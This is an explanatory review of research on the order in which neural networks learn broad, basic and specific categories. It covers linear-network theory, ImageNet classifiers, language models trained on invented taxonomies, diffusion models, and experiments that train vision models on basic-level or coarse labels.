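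For the basic level to be the most coherent, they show, members of sibling categories need to have negative similarity, meaning that they tend to have opposite features. Suppose each superordinate category in the eight-item dataset gains two features that are +1 for one of its basic categories, −1 for the other and 0 for everything else. One such feature might be +1 for animals that bear live young, −1 for those that lay eggs and 0 for vehicles, to which the question does not apply. A terrier now has a similarity of 8 with itself, 7 with the spaniel, −1 with each bird and 0 with each vehicle. The eigenvalues become

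- Superordinate: (8 + 7 − 1 − 1) − 0 = 13
- Basic: (8 + 7) − (−1 − 1) = 17
- Subordinate: 8 − 7 = 1

The deep network now learns the basic contrasts first, at about 2.0 units of time compared with 2.3 for the superordinate contrast. The new features make dogs more like each other and less like birds. Both changes strengthen the dog–bird contrast, but they cancel out for "animal".

This condition is hard to meet. With one extra feature per superordinate instead of two, the similarity between dogs and birds is zero and the two levels tie at 13. In any evenly branching hierarchy, the basic contrast is stronger than the superordinate one only if members of sibling categories are less similar to each other than to members of a different superordinate. In the modified dataset, a terrier has less in common with a robin than with a ferry, which is implausible for real animals.

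The result also depends on how the features are coded. If "bears live young" and "lays eggs" are two separate features, each either present or absent, the similarity between a terrier and a robin returns to 1. Splitting all the new features this way gives eigenvalues of 17, 13 and 1, so the broad contrast comes first again, even though the facts about the animals are the same. The theory therefore shows that a basic-first order is possible, but not that everyday objects produce one. The objection that feature-based formulas depend on the researcher's choice of features applies here too.

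### Reconciling this order with basic-level names

Saxe and colleagues see no necessary conflict between broad-first learning and the human findings, because most of the evidence for a basic-level advantage comes from naming, which children learn after they have begun to form concepts. Rogers and McClelland had already explored this explanation with simulations in *Semantic Cognition* (2003). They trained a nonlinear network designed by David Rumelhart on 21 plants and animals. The network takes an item and a type of question, such as "robin" and "can", and produces the appropriate properties or names.

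To decide how often each kind of name should appear in the network's training, they counted words in recordings of two mothers talking to their children. They looked for 40 specific names, such as "robin" and "oak", and for one of the children, Adam, only three occurred. General words other than "animal" were rare or absent, and the most common basic name in each category occurred more often than the general name. So in their first simulation of naming, each basic name appeared three times as often as each general or specific name.

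After 200 passes through the training data, no name was active enough to count as a response. After 400, the network's internal activations separated plants from animals but not the kinds within each group. By 2,000 passes, the network gave the basic name (tree, flower, bird or fish) for all 16 items that had names at three levels. So the network could learn basic names first even though its activations had separated the broad categories first. When Rogers and McClelland damaged the trained network, the general names survived best, as they do in patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of concepts.

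Later in training, the simulation is less like people. By 8,000 passes the network was giving specific names to all 16 items, whereas most adults still say "bird". This happened because the researchers took the most specific name above a threshold as the response. The basic name was still the most active on average, which they interpret as meaning that it comes to mind fastest.

When every name appeared equally often, the basic level kept only a small advantage, which had nearly vanished after about 2,000 passes. But this condition was not quite neutral, because "animal" applies to 13 items and "robin" to only one. For the two words to appear equally often, the network had to see the robin labelled "robin" 13 times as often as "animal".

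In a further set of simulations, Rogers and McClelland kept the names equally frequent and changed which properties the items shared:

| Properties shared within | Names learned fastest |
|---|---|
| Broad groups only (plants, animals) | General |
| Intermediate groups only (trees, birds and so on) | Basic |
| No consistent groups | Specific |

They explain these results by generalization. When the network learns to call an oak a "tree", the change in its weights also affects its response to other items with similar activations. That helps if those items are other trees, which have the same name. But when it learns to call the oak an "oak", the same effect makes it more likely to call a pine an "oak" too, and further training has to correct the error. The easiest names to learn are therefore those shared by items that resemble each other and little else, much as Murphy and Brownell had proposed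 for people. Generalization also explains exceptions such as the penguin, which the network learned to call a "penguin" before it learned to call it a "bird". Its penguin was unlike the other birds, so what the network learned about them helped less.

Like Corter and Gluck, Rogers and McClelland think the frequency of basic names is more a result of the basic-level advantage than a cause of it. Their simulations do not test this claim, because Rogers and McClelland set the frequencies themselves. In the simulation with realistic frequencies, frequency produced most of the basic-level advantage. A language model trained on human text learns from those same frequencies, whatever caused them.

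### Limits of the theory

The exact solution applies to a linear network with nearly uncorrelated inputs and small initial weights. A linear network can reproduce any table of features if each item has its own input unit, but it can't reliably identify a dog in a photograph, because it can only compute weighted sums of pixel values. Saxe and colleagues proved their result only for the linear case, but their solution closely resembles the earlier simulations of Rumelhart's nonlinear network, which suggests that progressive differentiation does not depend on linearity. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to networks of ReLU units, a common nonlinear type that outputs zero whenever its input is negative.

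The assumption about inputs is harder to accept for images, because it means that the input for a terrier is no more like the input for a spaniel than like the input for a ferry. The same three researchers had first derived their solution in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), where they noted that the assumption holds exactly for whitened data, which has been transformed so that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Without whitening, even linear networks generally have no such solution, according to *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026). *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) explains that there is an exception when the correlations among the inputs line up with the modes. That paper also finds that the early stages of learning a hierarchy change substantially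 when the network has bias terms, the constants that most practical networks add to their activations whatever the input.

Correlated inputs also weaken the contrast between deep and shallow networks. A shallow network with a single weight matrix learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. If photographs of animals look alike and differ from photographs of vehicles, even a shallow network may learn the broad distinction first. So an image classifier that learns broad categories first may not do so for the reason Saxe and colleagues give.

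The initial weights matter because the sigmoidal curves depend on both layers starting out weak. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, derived exact solutions for a wider range of starting points, still with whitened inputs. Small, balanced weights lead to rich learning, in which the internal activations reorganize and the modes emerge in stages. Large weights can lead to lazy learning, in which the activations barely change and errors shrink exponentially, much as in a shallow network. Small weights can also lead to lazy learning if one layer is much stronger than the other, because the stronger layer then passes on a nearly constant signal and the network can learn each mode without both layers having to grow. The original theory also doesn't cover networks that have already learned something, so it can't be used directly to predict the effects of training an existing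 model further.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend the argument to language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. Instead of items and features, they use a table of which words can follow which contexts, and they show that modes with larger singular values develop sooner. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…". It distinguished animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned finer classes, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th. Their proof treats the activations for each context as freely adjustable and measures error by squared differences. With cross-entropy, the measure language models normally train on, they observed the same order but could not prove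 it.

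## The order in which image classifiers and language models learn category levels

The linear theory predicts that a network learns to tell animals from vehicles before it can tell dogs from birds, but real image classifiers have many more layers and learn from photographs. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) tracked several of these classifiers as they trained on ImageNet and measured how early each one learned broad and narrow categories.

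### Scoring a 1,000-class classifier at broader levels

A standard ImageNet classifier is trained only on labels for 1,000 specific classes. It scores each class and predicts the one with the highest score. Malashin and colleagues converted each prediction into a broader category by moving up the WordNet hierarchy. If the network classified a terrier as a spaniel, for example, they marked it wrong on the exact class but right on "animal".

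The broadest level had three superclasses: artefacts (522 classes), animals (398) and everything else (80). By the end of training, a widely used 50-layer network called ResNet-50 chose the right class for 79 percent of the test images and the right superclass for 97.7 percent.

Some of this difference is luck, because a wrong answer can still fall in the right superclass. If a network gets a share p of the exact classes right and its mistakes are otherwise random, its expected accuracy on superclasses is

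p + (1 − p) × Σ q²

where q is the share of images in each superclass. For groups of these sizes, Σ q² is 0.44. A network with 79 percent accuracy on exact classes should therefore score about 88 percent on three superclasses even if the groups mean nothing.

To isolate the effect of meaning, the researchers shuffled the 1,000 classes into three random superclasses of the same sizes, so that one might contain terriers, teapots and canoes. ResNet-50 scored 87.6 percent on these, close to the formula's prediction. When it chose the wrong class, that class was still in the correct random superclass about 41 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the real superclasses.

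The random groups matter even more for measuring speed. The researchers counted how many epochs, or passes through the training images, a network needed to reach 95 percent of its best accuracy at a given level. Out of 200 epochs, ResNet-50 needed 6 for the real superclasses and 64 for the random ones. Terriers, teapots and canoes don't look alike, so a network can sort images into random groups only by recognizing the individual classes. By the formula, it reaches the 95 percent mark for random groups when it gets about 70 percent of the exact classes right. It can reach the mark for real groups much sooner by learning what animals have in common.

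The early lead for real superclasses also appeared in a smaller ResNet, in MobileNet-V3 and in ViT-B/16, an image transformer. It held when the researchers took 72 superclasses directly from one level of WordNet instead of grouping the classes by hand. ResNet-50 then needed 31 epochs for the real groups and 114 for random ones. The lead was smaller on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images with only five classes in each superclass.

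The stages of learning overlap, however. Accuracy on the broad categories kept improving until the end of training, and their lead over the narrow categories came almost entirely from the first 10 to 20 epochs. After that, the errors at both levels approached their final values at about the same relative rate.

Malashin and colleagues tested two simple explanations for why networks learn broad categories first, and found evidence against both. The first was that early layers, which settle sooner than late ones, already contain enough information to recognize broad categories. But simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations always recognized superclasses most accurately from the top layer. The second was that broad categories depend on coarse patterns of light and dark, which a network might learn before fine detail. If so, blurring the images should do less harm early in training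 than late, but it did not. The researchers favour a third explanation, that features common to many classes get more training than features of a few. This agrees with the linear theory, in which networks learn a contrast faster when it accounts for more of the data.

### Broad to narrow, with no peak in the middle

Three superclasses can show that "animal" comes before "terrier", but not where "dog" belongs in the order. The most useful evidence on that question comes from a further analysis of ResNet-50 with animal images only, which the researchers divided into between two and 18 groups:

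| Number of animal groups | Epochs, real groups | Epochs, random groups | Random divided by real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 96 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 20 | 109 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 | 2.4 |

The time needed to learn the real groups rises at every step, whereas it would drop at one of the middle rows if the network learned an intermediate level first. Random groups take about eight times as long as real ones for two, three and four groups, and the ratio then falls to 2.4 for 18 groups, so it has no clear peak either.

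These groups match the basic level poorly, though. The 18 narrowest include "reptile", "domestic cat" and "terrier", which most people would place at three different levels. WordNet's structure also separates domestic animals from chordates (animals with a spinal cord or similar structure) when all 1,000 classes are divided into seven superclasses, although every dog is a chordate. The table therefore shows that the network learned larger groups earlier, but not when it learned to tell dogs from cats or birds.

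The scoring method also makes it hard for a middle level to come first. An answer that is correct at the level of "dog" is also correct at the level of "animal", so raw accuracy at the broader level can never be lower. Dividing by the best accuracy at each level removes this guarantee but not the overlap between the scores. A network that could tell dogs from cats perfectly but confused both with vehicles would score badly on "dog", because every dog it mistook for a car would count as an error.

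A fairer test would measure each contrast separately. The researcher would show the network images of dogs and cats and compare only its scores for the dog and cat classes, then do the same for animals and vehicles and for terriers and spaniels. Guessing would be right half the time in each test. The categories would have to come from how people name things, not from a convenient level of WordNet. A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that directly tested whether any network learns the basic level first.

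### Neural collapse

A classifier that continues training after it has learned its classes can start to lose the relations between them. The usual training objective gives no credit for a near miss. If the network is equally confident in the right answer, it pays the same penalty whether it gives the rest of its confidence to another breed of dog or to a ferry. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020 where this leads when a network reaches nearly 100 percent accuracy on its training images. They called the result neural collapse and identified four changes in the last layer before the output:

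- The activations for all images of a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means move until they are equally far from one another and from their common centre.
- The output weights for each class line up with its class mean.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

The means of three classes end up at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and those of four classes at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from the centre, is −1/(C − 1). For 1,000 classes, the angle is almost exactly a right angle. In a fully collapsed network, the mean for terriers is therefore as far from the mean for spaniels as from the mean for ferries, and nothing in the last layer marks terriers and spaniels as dogs.

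Malashin and colleagues interpret training as gradually dividing the classes, from a few large clusters at first to a separate cluster for each class at collapse. To study the late stages, they trained a ResNet-152 for 350 epochs with settings chosen to produce collapse. Some of the four changes appeared earlier for the three real superclasses than for the 1,000 classes, but the superclass means never became equally spaced.

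In the more ordinary training of ResNet-50, the distances between classes in the network's activations correlated with the distances between the same classes in WordNet. The correlation rose rapidly in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the upper layers in the middle of training, and then began to fall.

The hierarchy weakened but did not disappear, even in the network trained for collapse. It was still visible in the last epoch when the researchers mapped the class means, which averages out the variation between images, although maps of activations for individual images suggested that the relations between classes had disappeared completely. Collapse on ImageNet was only moderate by the standard measures. It did not occur on images outside the training set, or when the researchers used data augmentation, the common practice of altering training images (by flipping them, for instance)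 so that a network cannot simply memorize them.

Someone looking for a "dog" category inside a classifier could therefore get different results at different stages of training. Even if the last layer has only a weak "dog" cluster, the network may have grouped the breeds together earlier in training.

### Learning categories from invented words

Language models learn from text that contains broad, basic and specific names, usually with unequal frequency. If a model treats robins and sparrows alike, researchers cannot easily tell whether it learned the category from their properties or from text stating that both are birds. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Latent Taxonomies* by inventing both the creatures and their properties.

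They based their test on what psychologists call property induction. People who hear that robins have sesamoid bones think sparrows are more likely than whales to have them too, even if they don't know what sesamoid bones are.

The invented hierarchy had eight entities, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", divided into two groups of four and then into pairs. All eight entities shared two properties, the members of each group shared two more, and the members of each pair shared another two. An entity therefore had six properties in common with the other member of its pair, four with the rest of its group, and two with the entities in the other group. The training text consisted of sentences such as "Research confirms that bisder chubbles bragely". None of the sentences named a category, so a model could learn the hierarchy only from which entities shared which properties.

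The researchers mixed these sentences into the training of Pythia and OLMo 2, two language model families with publicly released copies saved at many points in training. They trained partly trained models for 10,000 more steps on each model's original training text. During the first 5,000 steps, four of the 32 sequences in each batch contained the invented facts, which made up roughly 2 to 4 percent of the text.

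One entity also had an extra property, the probe, which the text never attributed to the other member of its pair, the target. Each of the six entities outside that pair had an extra property of its own as a control. The induction advantage measures how much more readily the model extends the probe to the target than it extends the controls:

induction advantage = average of [log p(probe | target) − mean log p(control | target)]

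The average covers 12 sentence templates, 10 of which did not occur in training. The training data never paired the target with any of these properties, so a positive value cannot come from memorizing a sentence that did. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers tested only properties that began with the same verb and compared only the probabilities of the adverbs that followed.

In both a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and an OLMo 2 model with a billion, the probe for the target became more probable than the controls and remained so as the invented text continued. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, the two probabilities became almost the same. Only those properties marked the two members of a pair as related, so the comparison links the effect to the hierarchy rather than to accidental features of the names or sentences.

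The models' activations also reflected the hierarchy. The more categories two entities shared, the more similar their activations were. A clustering method that matches the entities in pairs, then matches the pairs, and so on, recovered the invented hierarchy exactly for the OLMo 2 model and almost exactly for the Pythia model. It did not do so for either model before they were given the invented text.

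This method always produces an evenly branching tree, so only the way it groups the entities is evidence. There are 315 ways to arrange eight entities in such a tree, so an exact match by luck is unlikely.

The experiment provides less evidence about the order of learning. The induction advantage compares the other member of a pair with everything outside the pair, so it tests only the narrowest category. Based on the counts of shared properties, the linear theory would predict that the division into two groups of four (singular value about 3.5) is learned before the division into pairs (about 2). Sobotka and colleagues do not report the separate learning times needed to check this. Their hierarchy also has nothing like a basic level, because every category has the same number of properties of its own.

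The researchers also found, surprisingly, that larger models had a smaller induction advantage when given the same invented text. This held across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models of one and seven billion. The larger Pythia models also memorized the stated facts faster. The researchers suggest that a large model can store each fact separately, while a small one has to rely on the categories. Their measurements fit this explanation but do not isolate the cause. Developers also usually train larger models on more text, and the extra text might restore the advantage. In a separate comparison of copies of the same model saved at different points in training, copies that had already received more ordinary training generally developed a larger advantage.

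The facts and the induction advantage faded within a few hundred steps once the invented text stopped appearing in training. Models that learned one hierarchy and then trained on a conflicting one gradually lost the old grouping, and they learned the new one less well than models that had never learned the first. A few examples in a prompt could also make a model generalize by a different grouping from the one it learned in training. The categories a researcher finds in a language model may therefore depend on its recent training text and the prompt, as well as on its training as a whole.

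### Word statistics and the order of learning

Nava and Wyart (2026) show in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that, for real words, a broad-to-narrow structure can come from how often words appear near each other. They found that words close together in WordNet, such as "tree" and "plant", co-occur more often than words far apart in it. They put these co-occurrences in a table, adjusted for how common each word is, and split the table into independent patterns, much as the linear theory does with its table of features.

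They proved that in an evenly branching hierarchy, the strongest patterns separate the broadest branches and weaker patterns separate progressively finer ones. The split between animals and plants has more levels of words beneath it than the split between birds and fish, so its leading pattern is at least as strong. They found the predicted structure in word2vec, an older method that represents words by their co-occurrences, and in the output layer of the language model Gemma 2B.

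This order ranks patterns by their strength in finished models. It matches the order of learning only if training picks up the strongest patterns first, and Nava and Wyart leave the training of transformers as an open problem. Zhao and Thrampoulidis linked strength to learning time under simplifying assumptions, and their small transformer learned animals and plants before finer classes. They also ran a test with no hierarchy, in which two classes appeared in many contexts and two appeared in only one context each. The model separated the common classes by step 13, began to recognize the rare ones around step 30, and stopped confusing the rare ones with each other by step 55.

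Frequency alone can therefore cause a network to learn some category levels before others. Broad categories have an advantage partly because they include more examples, and basic-level words may have one because people use them often, as in Rogers and McClelland's naming simulation. To measure the effect of level separately, researchers would need text in which broad, basic and specific words are equally frequent.

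Other studies track how language models learn meaning during training but do not separate category levels. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that, in more than one model family, the vectors assigned to individual words acquire their semantic structure very early.

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) studies a model trained on English and Japanese using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The features changed from fine-grained ones early in training to abstract ones later. A fine-grained feature here is one that responds to a particular token (a word or piece of a word), while an abstract feature responds to different words with related meanings. A feature for the single token "dog" would therefore be fine-grained, even though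 "dog" is a basic-level category. The result is thus compatible with a model that learns "animal" before "terrier", although it appears to be the opposite of broad-to-narrow learning.

### Image generators

The word "hierarchy" causes a similar confusion in research on diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise step by step. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) found in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* that these models learn small-scale structure first. Models trained on an artificial grammar learned which neighbouring symbols fit together before learning the rules for longer stretches. Models trained on real text and images also became coherent over longer distances as training went on. The hierarchy in this study consists of parts and wholes, such as an ear, a head and a dog, rather than broad and narrow categories,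 so the result does not contradict the finding that classifiers learn broad categories first.

Two other studies deal with categories, but they examine the order in which a trained model makes decisions about one image. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, paused a model at 12 noise levels while it generated each of 320 images, and restarted it 12 times from each point. Khilar counted the kind of object as decided at a given noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts matched the original run, both at that level and at every lower one. The choice between a vehicle and an animal was settled at about twice the noise level at which the choice of animal was settled, and so earlier in generation. The classes were at the basic level, such as horse, dog and truck, so the study compares the superordinate level with the basic level and does not cover narrower categories.

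Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan (2026) argue in *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* that diffusion models have their own basic level. At each noise level, they located the prototypes, or typical images, towards which the model pulls a noisy picture. The model has a few broad prototypes at high noise and many narrow ones at low noise. They scored each noise level by how well its prototypes predicted images the model had not trained on. The score was highest at an intermediate noise level for both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

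The peak has a different source from the one in category utility, which favours broad categories because their names apply more often. Wang and colleagues do not weight their score by how often a name applies. The narrowest prototypes score lower because they stay so close to particular training images that they predict new ones poorly. The level they identify is also narrower than the label "basic" suggests, with 108 prototypes for a clothing dataset of ten classes, or about 11 per class. The researchers did not ask people to name or sort the pictures.

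## What training on broad, basic or specific labels does to a vision model

Many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, such as the dog breeds, are narrower than the basic level. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organizers of an annual contest chose the classes. No class could be above another in WordNet, so the list has dog breeds but no general "dog" class. For the first contest, in 2010, the organizers picked classes at random from the ones ImageNet then had and removed the obscure ones. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120.

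An ImageNet model has therefore learned a dog expert's categories, but its categories for some other things are broader. All acorns share one class, for example, and all hatchets share another. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) point out that a network trained from scratch on this mixture of basic and subordinate categories has to learn both at the same time, whereas people mostly learn the basic ones first.

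Several researchers have trained networks on broader labels to find out how much of a network's grouping comes from the labels and how much from how things look.

### Ecoset, a dataset of basic-level categories

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, built a dataset called ecoset to match everyday categories more closely. They scored English nouns by how often they occur in film and television subtitles and how concrete people rate them, then went through the 3,500 highest-scoring nouns by hand. They kept "dog" but dropped "animal" and "terrier", left out parts such as "wheel", and merged synonyms. Two researchers from outside the project checked the choices. Ecoset has 565 categories and more than 1.5 million images. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which level is basic is subjective. For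 example, their list includes "man", "woman" and "child", where others might have chosen "person".

They trained ten copies of each of two networks on ecoset, and another ten of each on ImageNet. One network was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the other was a ten-layer network designed to resemble the human visual system. They compared the networks with people using representational similarity analysis. In this method, researchers show the same pictures to a network and a person. For each pair of pictures, they measure how much the network's activations differ between the two pictures, and how much the person's brain scans differ. The correlation between these two sets of differences measures how similarly the network and the brain arrange the pictures. Researchers can also use people's judgments of similarity instead of brain scans.

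In the final layers, ecoset training raised the match with higher visual areas of the brain by up to 17 percentage points. A score of 100 percent on this scale means that the network explains as much of the variance in one person's data as the average of the other participants does. The match with people's similarity judgments rose by about six points. For the ten-layer network, ecoset training still had an advantage after the researchers cut both datasets to 565 classes with equal numbers of images.

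That control equalizes the amount of data but not its content. Only 24 percent of ecoset's categories have a counterpart among the ImageNet classes, so the networks were trained on different things as well as at different levels. The gain was largest for people and animals even though ecoset has proportionally fewer of them, which is some evidence that the level matters. But the gain does not extend to every comparison. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* describes a test of whether ecoset training gives AlexNet a human-like bias towards animals when it processes objects that resemble them. The similarities among its activations were strikingly like those of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

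### Basic labels against specific ones

A cleaner test is to keep the same images and change only the labels. In *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, Wang and Cottrell (2015) asked online workers to sort 1,860 WordNet categories (the ImageNet classes and the categories above them) into superordinate, basic and subordinate levels. After settling disagreements by hand, they had 308 basic categories. One of these, "dog", covered 118 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and more than a tenth of the training images.

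To test whether learning basic categories first would help a network learn specific ones later, researchers trained AlexNet on the basic categories and then on the 1,000 specific classes. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five highest-scoring ones.

| Training before the 1,000 classes | Top-five accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.13% |
| The same 1,000 classes | 81.16% |
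| 305 other WordNet categories, chosen at random | 81.17% |
| 308 basic categories | 81.48% |
| 308 basic categories, keeping their output weights | 82.14% |

Training for longer produced about half of the total gain of two points. Basic labels added 0.32 points, and keeping the output weights added another 0.66. Every dog breed then started with the weights the network had learned for "dog", which also gave the network information about which classes belong together. Wang and Cottrell give only one figure for each condition, so the 0.32 points could be due to chance.

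Wang and Cottrell then reused the networks' activations to classify two other collections of everyday objects, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. The network that had learned basic and then specific categories did best regardless of the number of examples. With the most examples, the network that had learned only basic categories was 3.4 points behind on Caltech-101 and 6.8 on Caltech-256. So specific labels may have helped even with Caltech-101, which contains many basic-level categories. However, the basic-only network had also trained for less time, and on about half as many images because they had capped the number per category.

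Jinsi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ecoset and then on ImageNet, but they varied the images instead of the labels. Their study therefore tests how blur affects learning at two levels. Networks that started with blurred images did better on both datasets than networks that saw sharp images throughout, but only when the images were grey.

Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, tested whether training on basic labels makes a network's activations more like human judgments, using Wang and Cottrell's 308 categories. They compared versions of Inception V3, a deeper network than AlexNet, with people's ratings of how similar 120 images were to one another. The version trained on basic labels explained 57 percent of the variance in the ratings, compared with 38 percent for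 the version trained on specific labels.

They also continued training each version with both sets of labels. The version that started with specific labels reached 57 percent, while the version that started with basic labels, as children do, reached 41 percent. An earlier study trained a different network on specific labels alone, and it matched the ratings about as well as the basic-label version did. Basic labels helped this network match the ratings, but other networks may not need them.

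The labels also affected how the activations clustered. On a two-dimensional map, dogs formed several clusters in the version trained on specific labels but only one in the version trained on basic labels. The basic-label version also separated natural things from artificial ones, although its labels did not include this distinction. So whether a researcher finds a single "dog" category in a classifier depends partly on whether the training labels included one.

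Peterson and colleagues also simulated a 2007 experiment by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum. People saw one or three Dalmatians labelled with an invented word, such as "dax", and then chose other things the word applied to. After one Dalmatian, they often included other dogs. After three, they did so less often. In the simulation, a test image at distance d from the example, or from the average of several examples, received a score proportional to

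e^(−nd)

where n is the number of examples. The researchers then divided all the scores by the highest one. The version trained only on specific labels extended the word to other breeds very weakly. The versions that had learned basic labels did so more readily, as people do.

The formula itself causes part of the narrowing from one example to three. If a poodle scores half as much as the best match after one example, the same distances give it (1/2)³, or one eighth, after three. So the evidence about labels comes from the difference between the networks. The test used only 88 of the 308 basic categories, because the other 220 contained fewer than three ImageNet classes. For those 220, the basic and specific labels differ little or not at all.

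### Superordinate labels before basic ones

In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) compared the basic level with the superordinate level above it. They chose 30 basic categories from ImageNet that belong to 10 superordinate categories. For example, "lion", "gazelle" and "orangutan" belong to "mammal". They trained a small network with about a million weights on one set of labels or on both in turn.

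The network that learned superordinate and then basic labels was the most robust to changes in the images. Its advantage was clearest when the researchers added noise or blur, but it was often no better than the other networks when they moved objects or changed the brightness. It also relied more on shape than the other networks did. When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, 59 percent of its answers that matched either object matched the shape. It was still far less robust than people, and its accuracy fell by about half after changes that people barely notice.

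The other measures gave less consistent results:

| Labels used in training | Accuracy on the 30 basic categories | Correlation with brain scans | Agreement with people on similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 87% | 0.50 | 56% |
| Superordinate only | 80% | 0.42 | 59% |
| Basic, then superordinate | 85% | 0.50 | 62% |
| Superordinate, then basic | 86% | 0.54 | 62% |

The researchers measured the accuracy in the first column by training a simple classifier on each network's activations. The superordinate-only network was never trained to tell a lion from a gazelle, but the classifier using its activations still picked the right one of 30 categories 80 percent of the time. The brain scans came from only three people, and the only significant difference among these four networks was between the two that began with superordinate labels.

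For the last column, people chose the odd one out of three objects from the same superordinate category, such as a lemon, an orange and a banana. The networks did not differ significantly on this test. When only two of the objects shared a superordinate category, the networks that had learned superordinate labels matched people's choices about 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the basic-only network.

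Ahn and colleagues also trained a network on meaningless superordinates, one of which combined flutes, lemons and lions, before training it on the basic categories. This network was sometimes as robust as the one that had started with real superordinates, so part of the benefit may come from learning a few large classes first, whatever they contain. Wang and Cottrell found random categories no more useful than extra training, but they measured accuracy on ordinary images rather than robustness to altered ones.

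### Eight classes instead of a thousand

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) examined how few classes a network needs to learn in order to resemble people. They made most of their labels from the activations of an existing network, which they call the source. One source was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text.

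They first recorded the source's activations for about 1.26 million ImageNet images. They then used principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions in these activations, ordered from most variation to least. Splitting the images at the median along the first direction gave two classes, and splitting at the median along each further direction doubled the number.

If b_j is 1 for an image above the median on direction j and 0 otherwise, its class number after n splits is

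y = 2ⁿ⁻¹b₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²b₂ + … + b_n

With three splits, for example, an image above the first median, below the second and above the third belongs to class 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. The classes have no names, but the images at the two ends of each direction suggest what it captures. CLIP's first direction separates natural objects from artefacts, and its second runs from big cats to fruit on branches.

A label chosen from eight gives at most 3 bits of information about an image, compared with about 10 bits for a label chosen from 1,000. Mehta and Bonner trained AlexNet-style networks from scratch on 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes, and on 1,000 ImageNet classes for comparison. They kept the images and training settings the same and took only the labels from the source. Their 1,000 classes came from the 2010 contest, so the 90 dog breeds added in 2012 cannot explain the results.

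They compared the networks with brain scans of eight people and recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. They also used about 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments that some 12,000 people had made about 1,854 kinds of objects. For each comparison, they chose a network's best layer using a separate set of images or objects.

The networks trained on as few as eight classes were at least as similar to high-level visual areas in people and macaques as the 1,000-class network was. Training made little difference to similarity with early visual areas. The eight-class networks matched human similarity judgments clearly better than the 1,000-class network did. The network with eight CLIP-derived classes matched these judgments more closely than the 1,000-class network for 82 percent of the kinds of objects, and on average in each of ten broad groups, such as animals, food and tools.

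That network also matched human similarity judgments better than every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP itself, but Mehta and Bonner did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Networks trained on broad labels with only ten images per ImageNet class, about 1 percent of the data, matched human judgments better than the 1,000-class network trained on all of it. Three larger architectures (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16), each trained once per condition, showed the same general pattern.

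The classes had to reflect something about what the images showed, not just be few in number. When Mehta and Bonner split the images by their raw pixels, which groups them by features such as brightness and contrast, the trained networks resembled the brain less than an untrained network did.

Labels derived from CLIP might also pass on knowledge from its much larger training set. To test this, Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class network on brain similarity and agreed better with human judgments. They scored slightly below the networks trained on CLIP-derived labels, so CLIP's knowledge may help, but broad labels don't need it to work.

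In another control, Mehta and Bonner took the labels from WordNet, replacing each class with a broader category at a fixed depth to produce 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 or 57 classes. Networks trained on 10 or more of these classes matched human judgments better than the network trained on 1,000 classes, but only the 57-class network surpassed it on similarity to the brain. Both measures rose with the number of classes, so eight classes is not optimal in general. Mehta and Bonner did not test any number between 64 and 1,000, which includes Wang and Cottrell's 308 basic categories and ecoset's 565. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether basic-level labels would do better still.

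Representational similarity analysis uses the activations as they are, so distinctions that strongly affect many activations have the most influence. In a further test, the researchers predicted the brain scans from the activations, giving each activation its own weight. Networks trained on eight broad classes then did nearly as well as the 1,000-class network, and those trained on 32 matched it. Training on 1,000 classes therefore seems to produce most of the information needed to predict the brain's responses, but with different emphasis. Keeping only the strongest components of the 1,000-class network did not reproduce the advantage of broad training.

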